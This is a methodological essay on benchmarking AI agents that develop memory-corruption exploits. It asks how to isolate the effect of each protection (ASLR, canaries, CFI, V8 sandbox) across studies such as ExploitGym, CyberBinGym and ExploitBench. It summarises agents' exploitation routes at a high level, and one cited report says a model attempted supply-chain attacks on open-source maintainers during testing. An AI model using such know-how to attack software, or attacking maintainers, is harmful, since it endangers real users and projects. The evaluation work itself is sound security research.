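
#### The last step

The final step doesn't isolate the effect of the sandbox, because Heelan changed several other things at the same time. He changed the task from starting a shell to writing a file, and removed the interpreter's built-in functions for using files and the operating system. Both changes probably made the task harder. But he also doubled the token budget to 60 million and raised GPT-5.2's reasoning setting, which should have made success more likely. Together, these changes could have made the final step harder or easier.

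Heelan stopped the experiment as soon as any agent succeeded, so the count could hardly have been higher than one, and one success in four runs is not a 25% success rate. He puts the cost of all four runs at about $150, including $50 for the successful one. At the same price per token, the other three had used roughly 33 million tokens each, not much more than half their budget, and some of them might have succeeded later.

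His two extra settings show how much a change of task can matter. Both had the same protections, but Opus 4.5 solved one and failed all ten runs of the other, where the exploit could not rely on fixed distances. This is the only point in the experiment where a model solved one setting and failed the next, and a protection was not the cause. The difference could be partly luck, because an agent that succeeds 10% of the time will fail ten runs in a row about a third of the time.

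### How far the results carry over

Heelan warns that ten runs per setting are too few to say firmly which model is better, although GPT-5.2 tended to be faster and to solve more and harder tasks. The warning also applies to comparisons between protections, where the differences may be smaller than between models (interval estimates for samples of this size come later).

His other main caveat is that success on QuickJS does not prove that the same agents could exploit a browser, because QuickJS has about a tenth of the code of the JavaScript interpreters in Chrome and Firefox and is at least ten times less complex. Later tests support this for the models he used. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit*, describe how Claude Opus 4.6 exploited a bug in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which was running in a stripped-down test program. Opus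 4.5, which had got past the shadow stack on QuickJS, failed when Anthropic gave it the same test. According to Anthropic, even Opus 4.6 turned the Firefox bugs it had found into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts.

Program size is less of an obstacle for newer models. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview used 21 of 41 bugs in Chrome's V8 engine to run its own code. A model that can do this might solve the first four QuickJS settings in nearly every run. Success rates would then all be near 100%, and only the effort per success could show differences between the protections.

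Nobody appears to have published such a rerun. An exact repeat would no longer test the same thing, because the bug is now public. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1144* (2026) describes a use-after-free in the same component of QuickJS-NG, a separately maintained version of the interpreter. It was made public on 19 January 2026, a day after Heelan's post, with a note that an exploit was available. The description in VulDB's *Submit #735538* matches Heelan's closely enough that the two are probably the same flaw. Heelan's repository also contains dozens of working exploits. A model trained after January 2026 may have seen any of this, in which case its success would partly reflect memory. A better comparison of newer models with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 would keep Heelan's settings, use a new bug of the same class, and run the old models on it too, for as long as their developers still offer them.

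## Benchmarks that switch protections on and off across many programs

Heelan tested one bug in several settings. Two benchmarks from 2026 cover far more bugs, all in real software, but their published results compare only two settings, with a group of protections either all off or all on. In both benchmarks, agents succeed much less often with the protections on. Some of that drop would have happened even with the protections off, because the researchers retested only tasks that an agent had already solved, and an agent can fail a task it solved before.

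### ExploitGym

The 898 vulnerabilities in ExploitGym fall into three domains, and Wang and colleagues gave each domain two toggles.

| Domain | Bugs | Toggles |
|---|---|---|
| Userspace programs | 520, from 161 projects | ASLR with PIE; stack canaries |
| V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine | 185 | ASLR; V8 heap sandbox |
| Linux kernel | 193 | KASLR; access to user namespaces |

The V8 heap sandbox replaces raw pointers among the engine's JavaScript objects with indices into a table, so an attacker who corrupts an object can't use it directly to reach arbitrary addresses in the process. KASLR applies ASLR to the kernel, loading it at a random address each time the machine starts. Linux user namespaces give an ordinary process administrator-like powers inside an isolated environment. The process can then reach parts of the kernel it otherwise couldn't, so the protected setting restricts user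 namespaces.

Restricting user namespaces differs from the other toggles because it may stop the agent from triggering the bug at all. ASLR and canaries leave the bug reachable but make it harder to use. If the agent fails because it can't trigger the bug, the result reflects how much kernel code it can reach and gives little evidence of how hard the bug is to exploit.

Wang and colleagues ran seven models with the protections off, giving each model one attempt of up to two hours per task. A success counted only if the agent used the bug it had been given. The researchers then switched the protections on and had each model retry the tasks it had solved.

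| Model | Userspace | V8 | Kernel | All domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |
| Four other models together | 30 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 38 → 0 |

The paper also gives totals of 37 userspace, 20 V8 and 12 kernel tasks that agents still solved with the protections on. These totals add up the models' results, so a task that both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved counts twice.

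Wang and colleagues conclude that the standard protections remain effective barriers but are probably not enough on their own. The stronger models kept a larger share of their successes: 29% for Mythos Preview, 18% for GPT-5.5 and 6% for GPT-5.4. They may be better at getting past protections, but they may also solve tasks more reliably in general and so would lose fewer successes in any rerun.

Comparisons between the domains are also uncertain, because the bugs differ as well as the protections. Mythos Preview kept 45% of its successes in V8 but only 23% in userspace. This might be because V8's protections are weaker or because the bugs are different. Some of the V8 tasks come from reports of flaws in the heap sandbox itself, and the sandbox can't be expected to do much against those.

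The published counts cover only two of the four possible configurations in each domain, so they don't separate the effects of the two toggles. Anyone could run the missing configurations with the benchmark's software, but nobody appears to have published results for a single toggle since. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a revised ExploitGym with 869 tasks and reports scores for two time limits, but doesn't break them down by protection.

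### CyberBinGym

*CYBERBINGYM* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents less information. The agent receives a compiled program from before a security fix and another from after it, without source code or a description of the bug. It must use the two programs to find the vulnerability in the old one, then exploit it. In 100 tasks from 53 projects, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 exploited 20 programs, Claude Opus 5 exploited six and the Chinese model Kimi K3 exploited none.

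The researchers then rebuilt the 20 programs that GPT-5.6 had exploited with stack canaries, PIE, full RELRO, NX and Fortify (a compiler feature that adds length checks to some of the C library's copying functions). GPT-5.6 exploited two of the rebuilt programs.

| | Original builds | Hardened builds |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks where the agent triggered the bug | 18 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Tasks where the agent exploited the program | 20 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
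| Average cost per task | $41.69 | $34.50 |
| Average time per task | 3.05 hours | 2.49 hours |
| Average calls to the model | 404 | 335 |

The first row drops from 18 to 15, but the added protections should hardly affect that result. Wijayadi and colleagues check whether an input triggers the bug on separate builds made to detect memory errors. A hardened program may be slightly harder to study, but the simpler explanation is that the agent's performance varies between runs. The same variation could account for some of the difference in the second row. The agent made far fewer calls on average than the nominal limit of 1,000, so most of the failures were probably not caused by running out of calls.

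The agents' logs give some evidence about individual protections. In one task, GPT-5.6 had originally exploited a stack overflow, but on the hardened build the canary check stopped the program. The agent found no way to reach the return address without damaging the canary, and no leak of the canary's value. Each new connection also had a new canary, so the agent couldn't build up the value through repeated guesses. Both successful exploits changed writable data outside the stack and reused existing code. They didn't alter the return addresses that canaries protect or the table that RELRO makes read-only.

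These logs show that a canary blocked at least one route, which is better evidence of a single protection's effect than anything in the totals. They can't show whether the agent would have found another route if, for example, PIE had been off. Wijayadi and colleagues also warn that the fall from 20 to two doesn't isolate the effect of hardening, because it also reflects variation in the agent's search and failures to deliver the exploit to the target service.

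### Successes that disappear by chance

Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of solving each of 100 tasks. It will solve about 20 in one pass. If the experimenter reruns only those 20 and changes nothing, the agent will solve about four of them. This apparent loss of 80% is regression to the mean, not the effect of a protection. A rerun of all 100 tasks would again produce about 20 successes, because the agent would also solve about 16 of the 80 tasks it failed the first time.

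If the agent has a chance pᵢ of solving task i in each run, the expected number of successes in a first pass is Σpᵢ. The expected number of tasks it solves both in that pass and in an unchanged rerun is Σpᵢ². An unchanged rerun would therefore repeat about Σpᵢ² / Σpᵢ of the first pass's successes. This share is 100% only if the agent solves every task either always or never.

#### An estimate for CyberBinGym

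Wijayadi and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 three times on each of 20 tasks to see how much repeated attempts help. It exploited 11.7% of the tasks with one attempt, 20% with two and 25% with three, averaged over all the ways of choosing one, two or three runs. These percentages are enough to work out how the successes were distributed:

- With one attempt, 11.7% of 60 runs is seven successes.
- With three attempts, 25% of 20 tasks is five tasks with at least one success.
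- Seven successes on five tasks can only be split as 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 or as 3, 1, 1, 1, 1.
- If a task has one success in three runs, two of the three possible pairs of runs include it, so it adds 2/3 to the two-attempt score. A task with more successes adds 1. The split 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 gives 20%, as published, and the other split would give 18.3%.

Each of the seven successes can be compared with the other two runs on the same task, for 14 comparisons in total. The other run also succeeded in four of them, two from each task with two successes. GPT-5.6 therefore repeated a success about 29% of the time. At that rate, about six of the 20 exploited programs would have been exploited again in a rerun without any hardening.

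The two observed successes should therefore be compared with about six, not 20. If the rate were exactly 29% and the tasks were independent, there would be two or fewer successes by chance about 5% of the time. This is some evidence that hardening helped, but far weaker evidence than a fall from 20 to two suggests.

The estimate is very crude because it relies on seven successes in five tasks. Wijayadi and colleagues also do not say how they chose the 20 tasks for the repeated runs. GPT-5.6 exploited 20% of the full set of 100 but averaged only 11.7% on these 20, so they may be harder than the rest. If so, the agent would probably repeat its successes on the full set more than 29% of the time, and more of the effect would be due to hardening.

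Another result in the paper points the other way. A single run of GPT-5.6 on a set of 20 tasks triggered 18 bugs and exploited five programs, the same totals that the three runs reached together. If that was one of the three runs, it solved all five tasks, and the other two runs succeeded in only two of their ten attempts at those tasks. At a repeat rate of 20%, a rerun with the protections unchanged would produce about four successes, and it would produce two or fewer about a fifth of the time. The published numbers are therefore not enough to tell whether the hardening had a large effect or quite a small one.

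#### What chance can explain in ExploitGym

The same problem affects ExploitGym, but the evidence that protections mattered is stronger there. Wang and colleagues ran Mythos Preview on the full set a second time, with the protections still off and a limit of six hours. According to their chart, it had solved 127 tasks after two hours and 204 by the end. It had solved 157 in the original two-hour run, so at least 30 of those successes had not come back after two hours even though the protections had not changed. (The agent may have paced itself differently with more time available.)

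Within six hours, Mythos Preview again solved at least 122 (78%) of the 157 tasks it had solved in its original run. The original runs of all seven models solved 190 different tasks between them, and the six-hour runs of Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 added only 49 more, for a total of 239. At least 155 of the 204 tasks that Mythos Preview solved within six hours were therefore among the 190. Its original run had missed only 33 of the 190, so it must have solved at least 122 (155 minus 33) both times.

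With the protections on, Mythos Preview repeated only 45 of its earlier successes. It could have repeated just as few within two hours with the protections off, but only if it had solved all its new tasks early and most of the old ones later. That is unlikely, because agents tend to be quick at the tasks they solve reliably. The protections probably explain most of the 112 successes it lost, and chance explains a minority.

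The four weakest models lost all 38 of their successes, which chance can't easily explain either. An unchanged rerun would lose all 38 as often as one time in twenty only if each success had the same independent chance of being repeated and that chance was below about 8%. GPT-5.5 wasn't run a second time with the protections off, so we can't tell how much of its fall from 120 to 21 is due to chance.

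### Running every task in both states

The remedy is to run every task several times with the protections off and several times with them on, then compare the average success rates. Lucky and unlucky runs in each state then cancel out on average. CyberPersistBench, a September 2026 benchmark that tests a different skill, ran all 128 of its tasks in both states.

The obvious reason to take the shortcut is cost. GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per task in ExploitGym, so another pass through all 898 tasks would have cost about $31,000. Most of that would have been spent on tasks the agent could not solve even without the protections, where switching them on can hardly lower its success.

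A cheaper design also avoids the bias. The experimenter can run every task once with the protections off, select the tasks that the agent solves, discard those first results, and then run the selected tasks again with the protections on and off. The agent will have solved some of these tasks by luck, but it will also fail them in some of the new runs without protections, so they no longer exaggerate the effect. For the 20 programs in CyberBinGym, three new runs in each state would take 120 runs and cost about $4,600 at the average prices in the paper. The result would apply only to tasks that the agent has some chance of solving.

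### Scores with the protections on

The 41 V8 bugs on which Mythos Preview was tested come from ExploitBench, a benchmark by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley. According to the research group Epoch AI, its targets are V8's default release builds, with the heap sandbox, ASLR and stack canaries on. ExploitBench has no matching results with these protections off, so its scores measure what an agent can do against a protected program, but not how much the protections slow the agent down.

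ExploitBench records where an agent stops by dividing exploitation into 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own code, and checking each one automatically. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the models compared could reach or trigger the bugs. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and later models gained any primitives inside the heap sandbox, and only Mythos Preview could reliably escape it, doing so for more than half of the bugs. The sandbox therefore looks like the main obstacle for the weaker models. Confirming this would require running the same models with the sandbox off.

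Newer models have done much better, although their developers report different figures:

| Model | Result on ExploitBench | What the result counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 21 of 41 bugs | Bugs for which at least one of six runs ended in code execution | Cheng and colleagues |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 222 of 410 runs (54%) | Runs that ended in code execution | Anthropic |
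| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | Capabilities shown over five attempts per bug | OpenAI, Socket |

Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 ten times on each bug. In half of these runs, the testing software prompted the model to keep trying if it stopped early. This raised the average slightly, from 11.8 to 12.6 of the 16 capabilities.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced the model, reported the perfect score. That score isn't comparable with Anthropic's 54%. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, it combines what the model demonstrated in five attempts at each bug. If one success in five earns full credit, a model with a 56% chance of exploiting each bug on any one attempt would have an even chance of scoring 100%. GPT-6 Astra may be much more reliable than that, but the score can't show whether it is. Heelan's count of solved settings had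 the same weakness.

The bugs are also public, and Socket reports that OpenAI warned earlier exposure to them may have inflated the score. OpenAI therefore built another test from recently disclosed bugs, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39.0% on a version of ExploitBench with bugs from the previous three months. The newer bugs may be harder, so the gap between 100% and 39% can't be attributed to earlier exposure alone. But if a model has already seen how someone exploited a protected program, its success could make the protections look weaker than they are.

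Campus Technology reports that during the tests on recent bugs, GPT-6 Astra also found two previously unknown vulnerabilities and used them in an exploit. This is a problem for an experiment that is supposed to use the same bug throughout. If the agent switches to a different bug when the protections go on, the difference in success no longer measures how much harder the protections make the original bug to exploit.

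With protections off, some older targets have become too easy. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147 and asked it to exploit them in the browser's JavaScript engine, which ran without the process sandbox and some other defences. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 runs, or 98%. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88% and Opus 5 in 52%.

The engines, bugs and instructions all differ between Firefox and V8, so the difference between 98% on Firefox and 54% on V8 doesn't measure the effect of the protections. Switching protections on and off for the Firefox bugs could still reveal the effect of a strong protection, but detecting a weak one would require harder bugs or a measure of effort.

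## Choosing the program and the bug classes

Switching a stack canary on and off in a program with a heap bug will probably make no difference to the agent, because the exploit normally leaves the canary intact. The marginal difficulty of zero is correct for this bug, but it is not evidence that canaries are weak. The experimenter therefore has to choose a bug that the studied protections can affect before planning builds or runs.

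### Which protections can affect which bugs

The next table covers five common bug classes, two of which have not come up yet. In a format string bug, the program passes a user's text to a printing function as formatting instructions, which can let an attacker read and write memory. In a type confusion bug, the program treats an object as if it had a different type, so it may use ordinary data as an address.

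The marks follow the attack steps that Szekeres and colleagues describe, for an attacker who wants to hijack control flow. "Direct" means the protection closes or obstructs a usual way of exploiting the bug. "Indirect" means the protection matters only on some attack routes, or the bug itself often gives the attacker what is needed to bypass it.

| Bug class | NX | ASLR with PIE | Stack canary | Full RELRO | CFI on calls |
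|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contiguous stack overflow | Direct | Direct | Direct | Indirect | Indirect |
| Heap overflow | Direct | Direct | None | Indirect | Direct |
| Use-after-free | Direct | Direct | None | Indirect | Direct |
| Format string | Direct | Indirect | None | Direct | Indirect |
| Type confusion | Direct | Direct | None | Indirect | Direct |

NX and ASLR affect every class because they act late in the attack, when the attacker needs somewhere to redirect execution. The other three protect particular stored addresses, so they matter only if the attacker would otherwise use them. A shadow stack would be rated "indirect" wherever the canary is rated "none", because it also detects a return address overwritten through a write primitive.

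Even a direct mark doesn't mean that the protection will stop a given exploit. In *SoK: A Practical Guideline and Taxonomy to LLVM's Control Flow Integrity*, Houy, Kreyssig and colleagues (2025) built four real programs with and without each of Clang's seven CFI checks and ran a public exploit or crashing input against them. The check on indirect calls stopped the attacks on a heap overflow in sudo and a stack overflow in the speech synthesiser eSpeak NG, both of which had corrupted function pointers. None of the checks caught the use-after-free in Bento4, an MP4 library, or the type confusion in the XML library libxmljs. However, the public inputs for those two bugs only crash the program and never redirect a call, so they cannot show how well CFI would resist a real exploit.

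A bug's reported class can also differ from what the agent exploits. Two of GPT-5.6's exploits in CyberBinGym worked on the hardened builds. Wijayadi and colleagues had classed one of the bugs as temporal, but the agent used it to write out of bounds. They had classed the other as spatial, but the agent used a pointer to a released object. On an ordinary build of the encryption program GnuPG, Claude Opus 5 turned a use-after-free labelled as a read into a controllable write. Along with the class, the experimenter should therefore describe which memory the bug reaches, whether it reads or writes, how much the attacker controls and how often the attacker can trigger it.

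### Bugs that make protections look cheap

A bug that quickly lets the agent read and write any memory will make most protections look easy to bypass, as the QuickJS bug probably did for ASLR and full RELRO.

A program that runs the attacker's own scripts makes this worse, because a script can read an address and use it immediately. Five of the six exploits that Szekeres and colleagues list as having bypassed both NX and ASLR had this advantage. Results from an interpreter or a browser may therefore understate how much ASLR hinders an attack on a network server that accepts only fixed kinds of message.

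The experimenter can also vary the strength of the bug. One version of the program might let the attacker write a few bytes past a buffer, and a second might also send some memory back to the attacker. If ASLR greatly reduces success on the first version but hardly reduces it on the second, its value depends on the attacker having no way to read memory, which a test with only one version could not show.

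### Hard or impossible

If an agent fails every run on a configuration, the exploit may be too hard for it, or no exploit may exist. A better model could succeed only in the first case. To tell the two cases apart, the experimenter needs a working human-written exploit for each configuration. An exploit that works with every protection on will usually work with some of them off, after small adjustments for differences between the builds, so one exploit may be enough. The experimenter still has to test it on every build and make sure the agent can't access it.

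CyberBinGym lacks such solutions. At least one agent exploited 22 of its 100 tasks, which proves only that those tasks are solvable on the original builds. GPT-5.6 failed on 18 of the 20 hardened programs, and the hardening may have made some of those tasks impossible. The stack overflow that the canary stopped is a plausible example.

Other failures clearly come from a lack of skill. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes an agent that kept trying unsuitable methods on a bug in the hardened Linux kernel. It found the right approach only after an expert explained how the kernel managed the memory involved. The exploit they completed together won in kernelCTF, Google's reward programme for kernel exploits, so the task was possible, though hard for the agent.

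Expert opinion can't replace a working solution. Lee and Brumley (2026) report in *ExploitBench* that Claude Mythos Preview got much more from some of the V8 bugs than experienced researchers had expected an attacker to get. In one case, the model carried out a plan that Lee and someone who had written an earlier exploit had discussed and rejected as too complex to work reliably. If no solution is known for a configuration, the experimenter should say so rather than call the configuration secure.

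### Room for a difference

A protection's effect is hard to detect if the agent's success rate is close to 0% or 100% on every configuration. A success rate of roughly 70% to 90% with every protection off, and above 10% with every protection on, would leave room to detect most effects.

The same bug can be too hard for one model and too easy for another. In the main setting of ExploitBench, with V8's default protections on, Mythos Preview ran its own code in all three attempts at one bug in WebAssembly, a compact format for browser programs. GPT-5.5 also made three attempts and never succeeded. Three attempts are too few for a reliable rate, but an experiment on this bug alone would probably reveal little about either model. Comparing models that differ this much requires several bugs, ranging from easy to hard.

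A few pilot runs on the bare and full configurations are enough to find suitable bugs, as long as the experimenter excludes the pilot results from the main comparison.

### Bugs the model has not seen

A model that has seen an exploit for the bug will score higher, and the increase may differ between configurations. People usually write and publish an exploit for one set of protections, so a model that remembers it gets the most help on the configuration with those protections. This can exaggerate the effect of adding or removing protections in the other configurations.

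This conflicts with the need for a known solution. Wang and colleagues took some of ExploitGym's kernel bugs from kernelCTF, where submissions come with working exploits and detailed write-ups. The exploits prove that the bugs were exploitable under the contest's conditions, but a model may have read them or the write-ups. The benchmark's judge, another AI agent, therefore rejects attempts that reproduce a known public exploit.

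ExploitBench changes the relevant addresses between rounds of grading, so an address copied from a write-up earns no credit. Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions with fixed addresses, and none received any. A model can still remember the method, though. Lee and Brumley saw agents recall general techniques rather than complete exploits, but they do not claim to have ruled out memorisation in every case. Using a new bug with a private solution avoids most of the problem.

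### Purpose-written or real programs

A purpose-written program gives the experimenter the most control. It can contain one intended bug of a chosen strength, it has no published exploit, and its author can make sure that it works with every protection. Real programs are harder to control in several ways:

- **Other bugs.** In four of GPT-5.6's 20 successes in CyberBinGym, the agent judged the patched bug too weak and went on to exploit a different one.
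- **Features that help the attacker.** For one hardened program, an image decoder, the agent worked out the memory layout from addresses in the program's diagnostic messages. ASLR might have hindered it more without those messages.
- **Incompatibility.** When Houy and colleagues built Bento4 with one of the CFI checks, the check failed on old C++ code unrelated to the bug. An automatic scorer could mistake such a crash for a successful defence.
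- **Different defaults.** *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* notes that FreeBSD, which a model had reportedly exploited on its own, ships without stack canaries or kernel address randomisation by default. That success is therefore a poor guide to a hardened Linux kernel.

A small program may make protections look stronger than they are in practice, because it contains less code to reuse and fewer objects worth corrupting. In CyberBinGym, GPT-5.6 exploited 11 of 40 high-complexity tasks and 3 of 20 low-complexity ones. Wijayadi and colleagues suggest that larger programs may offer more useful primitives once the agent has a crash. The difference could also be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that small programs are easier to exploit.

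A good compromise is to plant a new bug in a real program of moderate size and write a private exploit for it. The agent then faces ordinary code, and the experimenter still knows what the bug allows. To check for other exploitable bugs, the experimenter can also run the agent on a build without the planted bug, where any success must come from something other than that bug.

### RIPE: 850 attacks in one program

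Researchers crossed attacks with defences long before AI agents could write exploits. Wilander, Nikiforakis and colleagues (2011), in *RIPE*, wrote a deliberately vulnerable program that attacks itself with buffer overflows and records which attacks succeed. Each attack combines five choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Where the overflowing buffer is | 4 |
| Which code pointer the attack changes | 16 |
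| Whether the overflow reaches that pointer directly or through another pointer | 2 |
| What kind of code the attack runs | 3 |
| Which function copies the data | 10 |

These options give 3,840 combinations, of which 2,990 are impossible in practice. The remaining 850 form the test suite. Wilander and colleagues ran it on an unprotected system and against seven defences, including these four:

| Set-up | Succeeded | Succeeded sometimes | Blocked |
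|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 838 | 12 | 0 |
| Copies of return addresses (StackShield) | 533 | 7 | 310 (36%) |
| Stack canary (ProPolice) | 501 | 9 | 340 (40%) |
| Bounds checks on text buffers (CRED) | 172 | 4 | 674 (79%) |
| NX and stack canary (Ubuntu 9.10) | 80 | 10 | 760 (89%) |

The canary's 40% is a share of the attacks on RIPE's list, not the probability that a canary stops an attack. ProPolice blocked most attacks that began on the stack but added no protection for buffers on the heap or in the program's other data, so a list with more heap attacks would have given it a lower score. ProPolice also rearranges local variables to keep overflows away from pointers, and some of its successes came from this rather than from the canary.

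Adding NX to the canary blocked another 420 attacks, or about half the list. This comparison is rough because the combined set-up was a complete Ubuntu release and may have differed in other ways. Wilander and colleagues did not test NX alone, so their results don't show how much the canary adds when NX is already on.

RIPE also could not test ASLR, because its attacking code is part of the program under attack and can look up the addresses that ASLR is supposed to hide.

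The suite has also aged badly. Jiang, Yap and colleagues reran it in 2021 for *RecIPE* (2022) and found that 51% of the attacks failed with no protection on. Counting those failures as successes for a defence would greatly overrate it. *MSTest*, by Ouyang, Xie and colleagues, attributes many such failures to malformed attack code. In an experiment with agents, the reference exploit has to work with every protection off before a failure in another configuration can count as evidence for a protection.

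A more basic limit is that RIPE's attacks are fixed, whereas a capable attacker who was blocked would look for another route. Wilander and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on how well a defence blocks these forms of attack, since each form has only one implementation. On QuickJS, Heelan's agents changed targets when he added CFI and again when he added a shadow stack. A fixed suite would have recorded each abandoned route as blocked, and it couldn't have measured how much work the agent needed to find the next one. RIPE is still a cheap way to find out which routes each toggle closes before paying for agent runs.

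### Success rates by bug class

CyberBinGym provides a breakdown by class for agents that can adapt. These are GPT-5.6's results on the original builds:

| Bug class | Triggered the bug | Exploited the program |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial errors | 37 of 40 | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Temporal errors | 18 of 20 | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Invalid pointer access | 13 of 15 | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| Invalid deallocation | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 (10%) |
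| Initialisation errors | 5 of 9 | 1 of 9 (11%) |
| Type errors | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 (0%) |

How easily the agent triggered a bug was a poor guide to whether it could exploit the program. It triggered all ten invalid deallocations but exploited only one. GPT-5.6 triggered temporal and spatial bugs about equally often but exploited three times as large a share of the temporal ones. If the two classes were equally exploitable, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 6% of the time. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), a study of models reproducing crashes in the Linux kernel, had hypothesised that temporal bugs would be harder because a model has to follow an object's lifetime.

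The gap between invalid pointer access and spatial errors is much harder to explain by chance. But the classes come from different programs, and the agent sometimes exploited a bug other than the one that determined the task's class. The table shows that class can matter when choosing bugs with a suitable success rate, but it doesn't show that class caused the differences.

ExploitBench suggests that bug class matters less for stronger models. Several of the eight publicly available models built primitives inside V8's heap sandbox from type confusions in WebAssembly, but none did so from bugs in the just-in-time compiler. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 of the 41 bugs in the main setting: six WebAssembly type confusions, three bugs in the compiler family and nine from a group of older bugs. Lee and Brumley conclude that bug class largely stops predicting success once a model can reliably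 build general primitives.

That conclusion is plausible, but a count of successes doesn't show the success rate for each class, and half of these successes come from a group defined by age. The conclusion also concerns overall success, not which protections hinder the model. Even if a stronger model exploits stack and heap bugs equally often, a canary will still mainly affect the stack bugs.

### How many bugs and classes are enough

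To support a conclusion about a bug class rather than a single bug, an experiment needs several bugs from different programs, because bugs in the same program share its code, objects and features. A large number of attacks does not ensure this variety. Ouyang and colleagues point out that RIPE generates all 850 of its attacks from a single template and covers no temporal bugs.

If a protection hinders the agent on all five bugs drawn at random from a class, it could still have no effect on up to 45% of the class, at the usual 95% confidence level. With ten bugs, that limit falls to 26%. Ten bugs per class is therefore a reasonable minimum for a claim about most of the class, if each bug gets enough runs to establish the effect on it.

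The number of classes depends on the protection. Stack overflows are enough to test a canary, as long as the experimenter limits the conclusion to them. A general claim about ASLR or NX should cover all five classes in the first table, which means about 50 bugs. At the $30 per run that Heelan paid for Opus 4.5, ten runs on each of 32 configurations would cost $9,600 per bug, or $480,000 for all 50. Comparing only the full configuration with the same configuration minus ASLR would cost $30,000 for all 50 bugs. It therefore makes sense to test every combination on a few bugs to study interactions, and to use the cheaper comparison to check whether the main result holds for the rest.

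## Building the matrix of configurations

Five toggles give 32 configurations. An experimenter can leave some out to save work, but this also removes some comparisons. The next table lists four designs. Its last column assumes a total of 480 agent runs, split equally among each design's configurations.

| Design | Configurations | What it estimates | What it can't separate | Runs on each side of a comparison |
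|---|---|---|---|---|
| All combinations (full factorial) | 32 | Every marginal difficulty and every interaction | Nothing | 240 for a main effect |
| Half fraction | 16 | Main effects and pairwise interactions, if larger interactions are negligible | The interaction of two protections from that of the other three | 240 for a main effect |
| Bare, full, each protection alone, each one removed | 12 | Each protection's effect on the bare and on the full configuration | An interaction with one protection from an interaction with another | 40 |
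| Ladder from bare to full | 6 | Each protection's effect at one step | A protection's effect from its place in the order | 80 |

The full factorial has only 15 runs per configuration, but every run helps to measure the effects of all five protections. To measure the effect of ASLR, the experimenter compares the 240 runs that had it with the 240 that didn't, then regroups the same runs to measure the effect of the canary. The design requires extra builds and checks, but a script can handle most of that work. It's the best choice for the first bug, when nobody knows how strongly the protections interact.

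The design with 12 configurations suits a developer who wants to know which protection to enable first on an unprotected program and which one a hardened product could do without. If ASLR slows the attacker by 0.2 on the bare configuration and by 0.6 when it is added last, it must interact with at least one other protection, but this design can't show whether that is NX, CFI or some combination.

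Some experimenters will care only about software as vendors ship it. Lee and Brumley object that switching off deployed protections changes the capability being measured. To stay close to real products, experimenters can test just six builds: the full configuration and the five with one protection removed. But if the protections back each other up, removing any one may leave the agent's success rate near 0%, and all six results will look the same.

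A ladder also needs six builds, but five protections can be added in 120 orders, and the drop at each step depends on the order, as it probably did on QuickJS. The design makes sense when the order is a real one, such as a vendor's release plan. A second ladder in the opposite order needs only four more configurations, because both ladders include the builds with no protections and with all five. If the drop from a protection differs between the two ladders by more than chance would explain, its effect depends on which protections were already on.

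### The rule behind the half fraction

Each protection gets the value +1 when it is on and −1 when it is off. The half fraction keeps the configurations in which the five numbers multiply to +1. The experimenter sets the first four protections in all 16 possible ways, and the rule then fixes the fifth.

In the row with NX and ASLR on and the canary and full RELRO off, the product of the first four settings is (+1)(+1)(−1)(−1) = +1, so CFI has to be on (+1). If NX is the only one of those four that is on, their product is −1, and CFI has to be off.

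This rule keeps every configuration with an odd number of protections on: five with one, ten with three, and the full configuration. It leaves out the bare configuration. The opposite half, where the product is −1, has the bare configuration, all ten pairs and the five configurations with one protection removed, but not the full one. Experimenters will nearly always want both the bare and full configurations, so it is worth adding whichever is missing, for a total of 17. Adding the full configuration to the opposite half also lets them measure how much the attacker gains when each protection is removed from the full set.

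Using only these 16 configurations means that some effects can't be separated. In every configuration, the product of the signs for NX and ASLR equals the product of the signs for the other three protections. The estimate of the interaction between NX and ASLR therefore includes the three-way interaction among the canary, RELRO and CFI. Similarly, the estimate of each protection's main effect includes the four-way interaction among the other protections.

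SAS's *The FACTEX Procedure*, a manual for software that constructs such designs, describes this loss as usually not serious, using the example of a chemical reactor with five settings, such as temperature and feed rate. The usual argument is that large interactions are rare and expensive to look for. ReliaWiki's *Two Level Fractional Factorial Designs* notes that in a full design with eight factors, 219 of the 255 effects are interactions of three or more factors. With five toggles, 16 of the 31 effects are interactions of this kind.

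Exploits may behave less conveniently than reactors. An attacker needs only one open route, so the success rate can stay high until several protections together close the last one. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of runs unless NX, ASLR and CFI are all on, and then in 20%. The canary and RELRO have no effect at all. These are the average success rates that the half fraction would show for those two:

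| | RELRO off | RELRO on |
|---|---|---|
| Canary off | 65% | 80% |
| Canary on | 80% | 65% |

The canary seems to help the attacker when RELRO is off and hinder it when RELRO is on. By the earlier definition, this is an interaction of 0.3, even though neither protection has any effect. It arises because each 65% is an average over four configurations, one of which has NX, ASLR and CFI all on, and the rule allows no such configuration in the other two groups.

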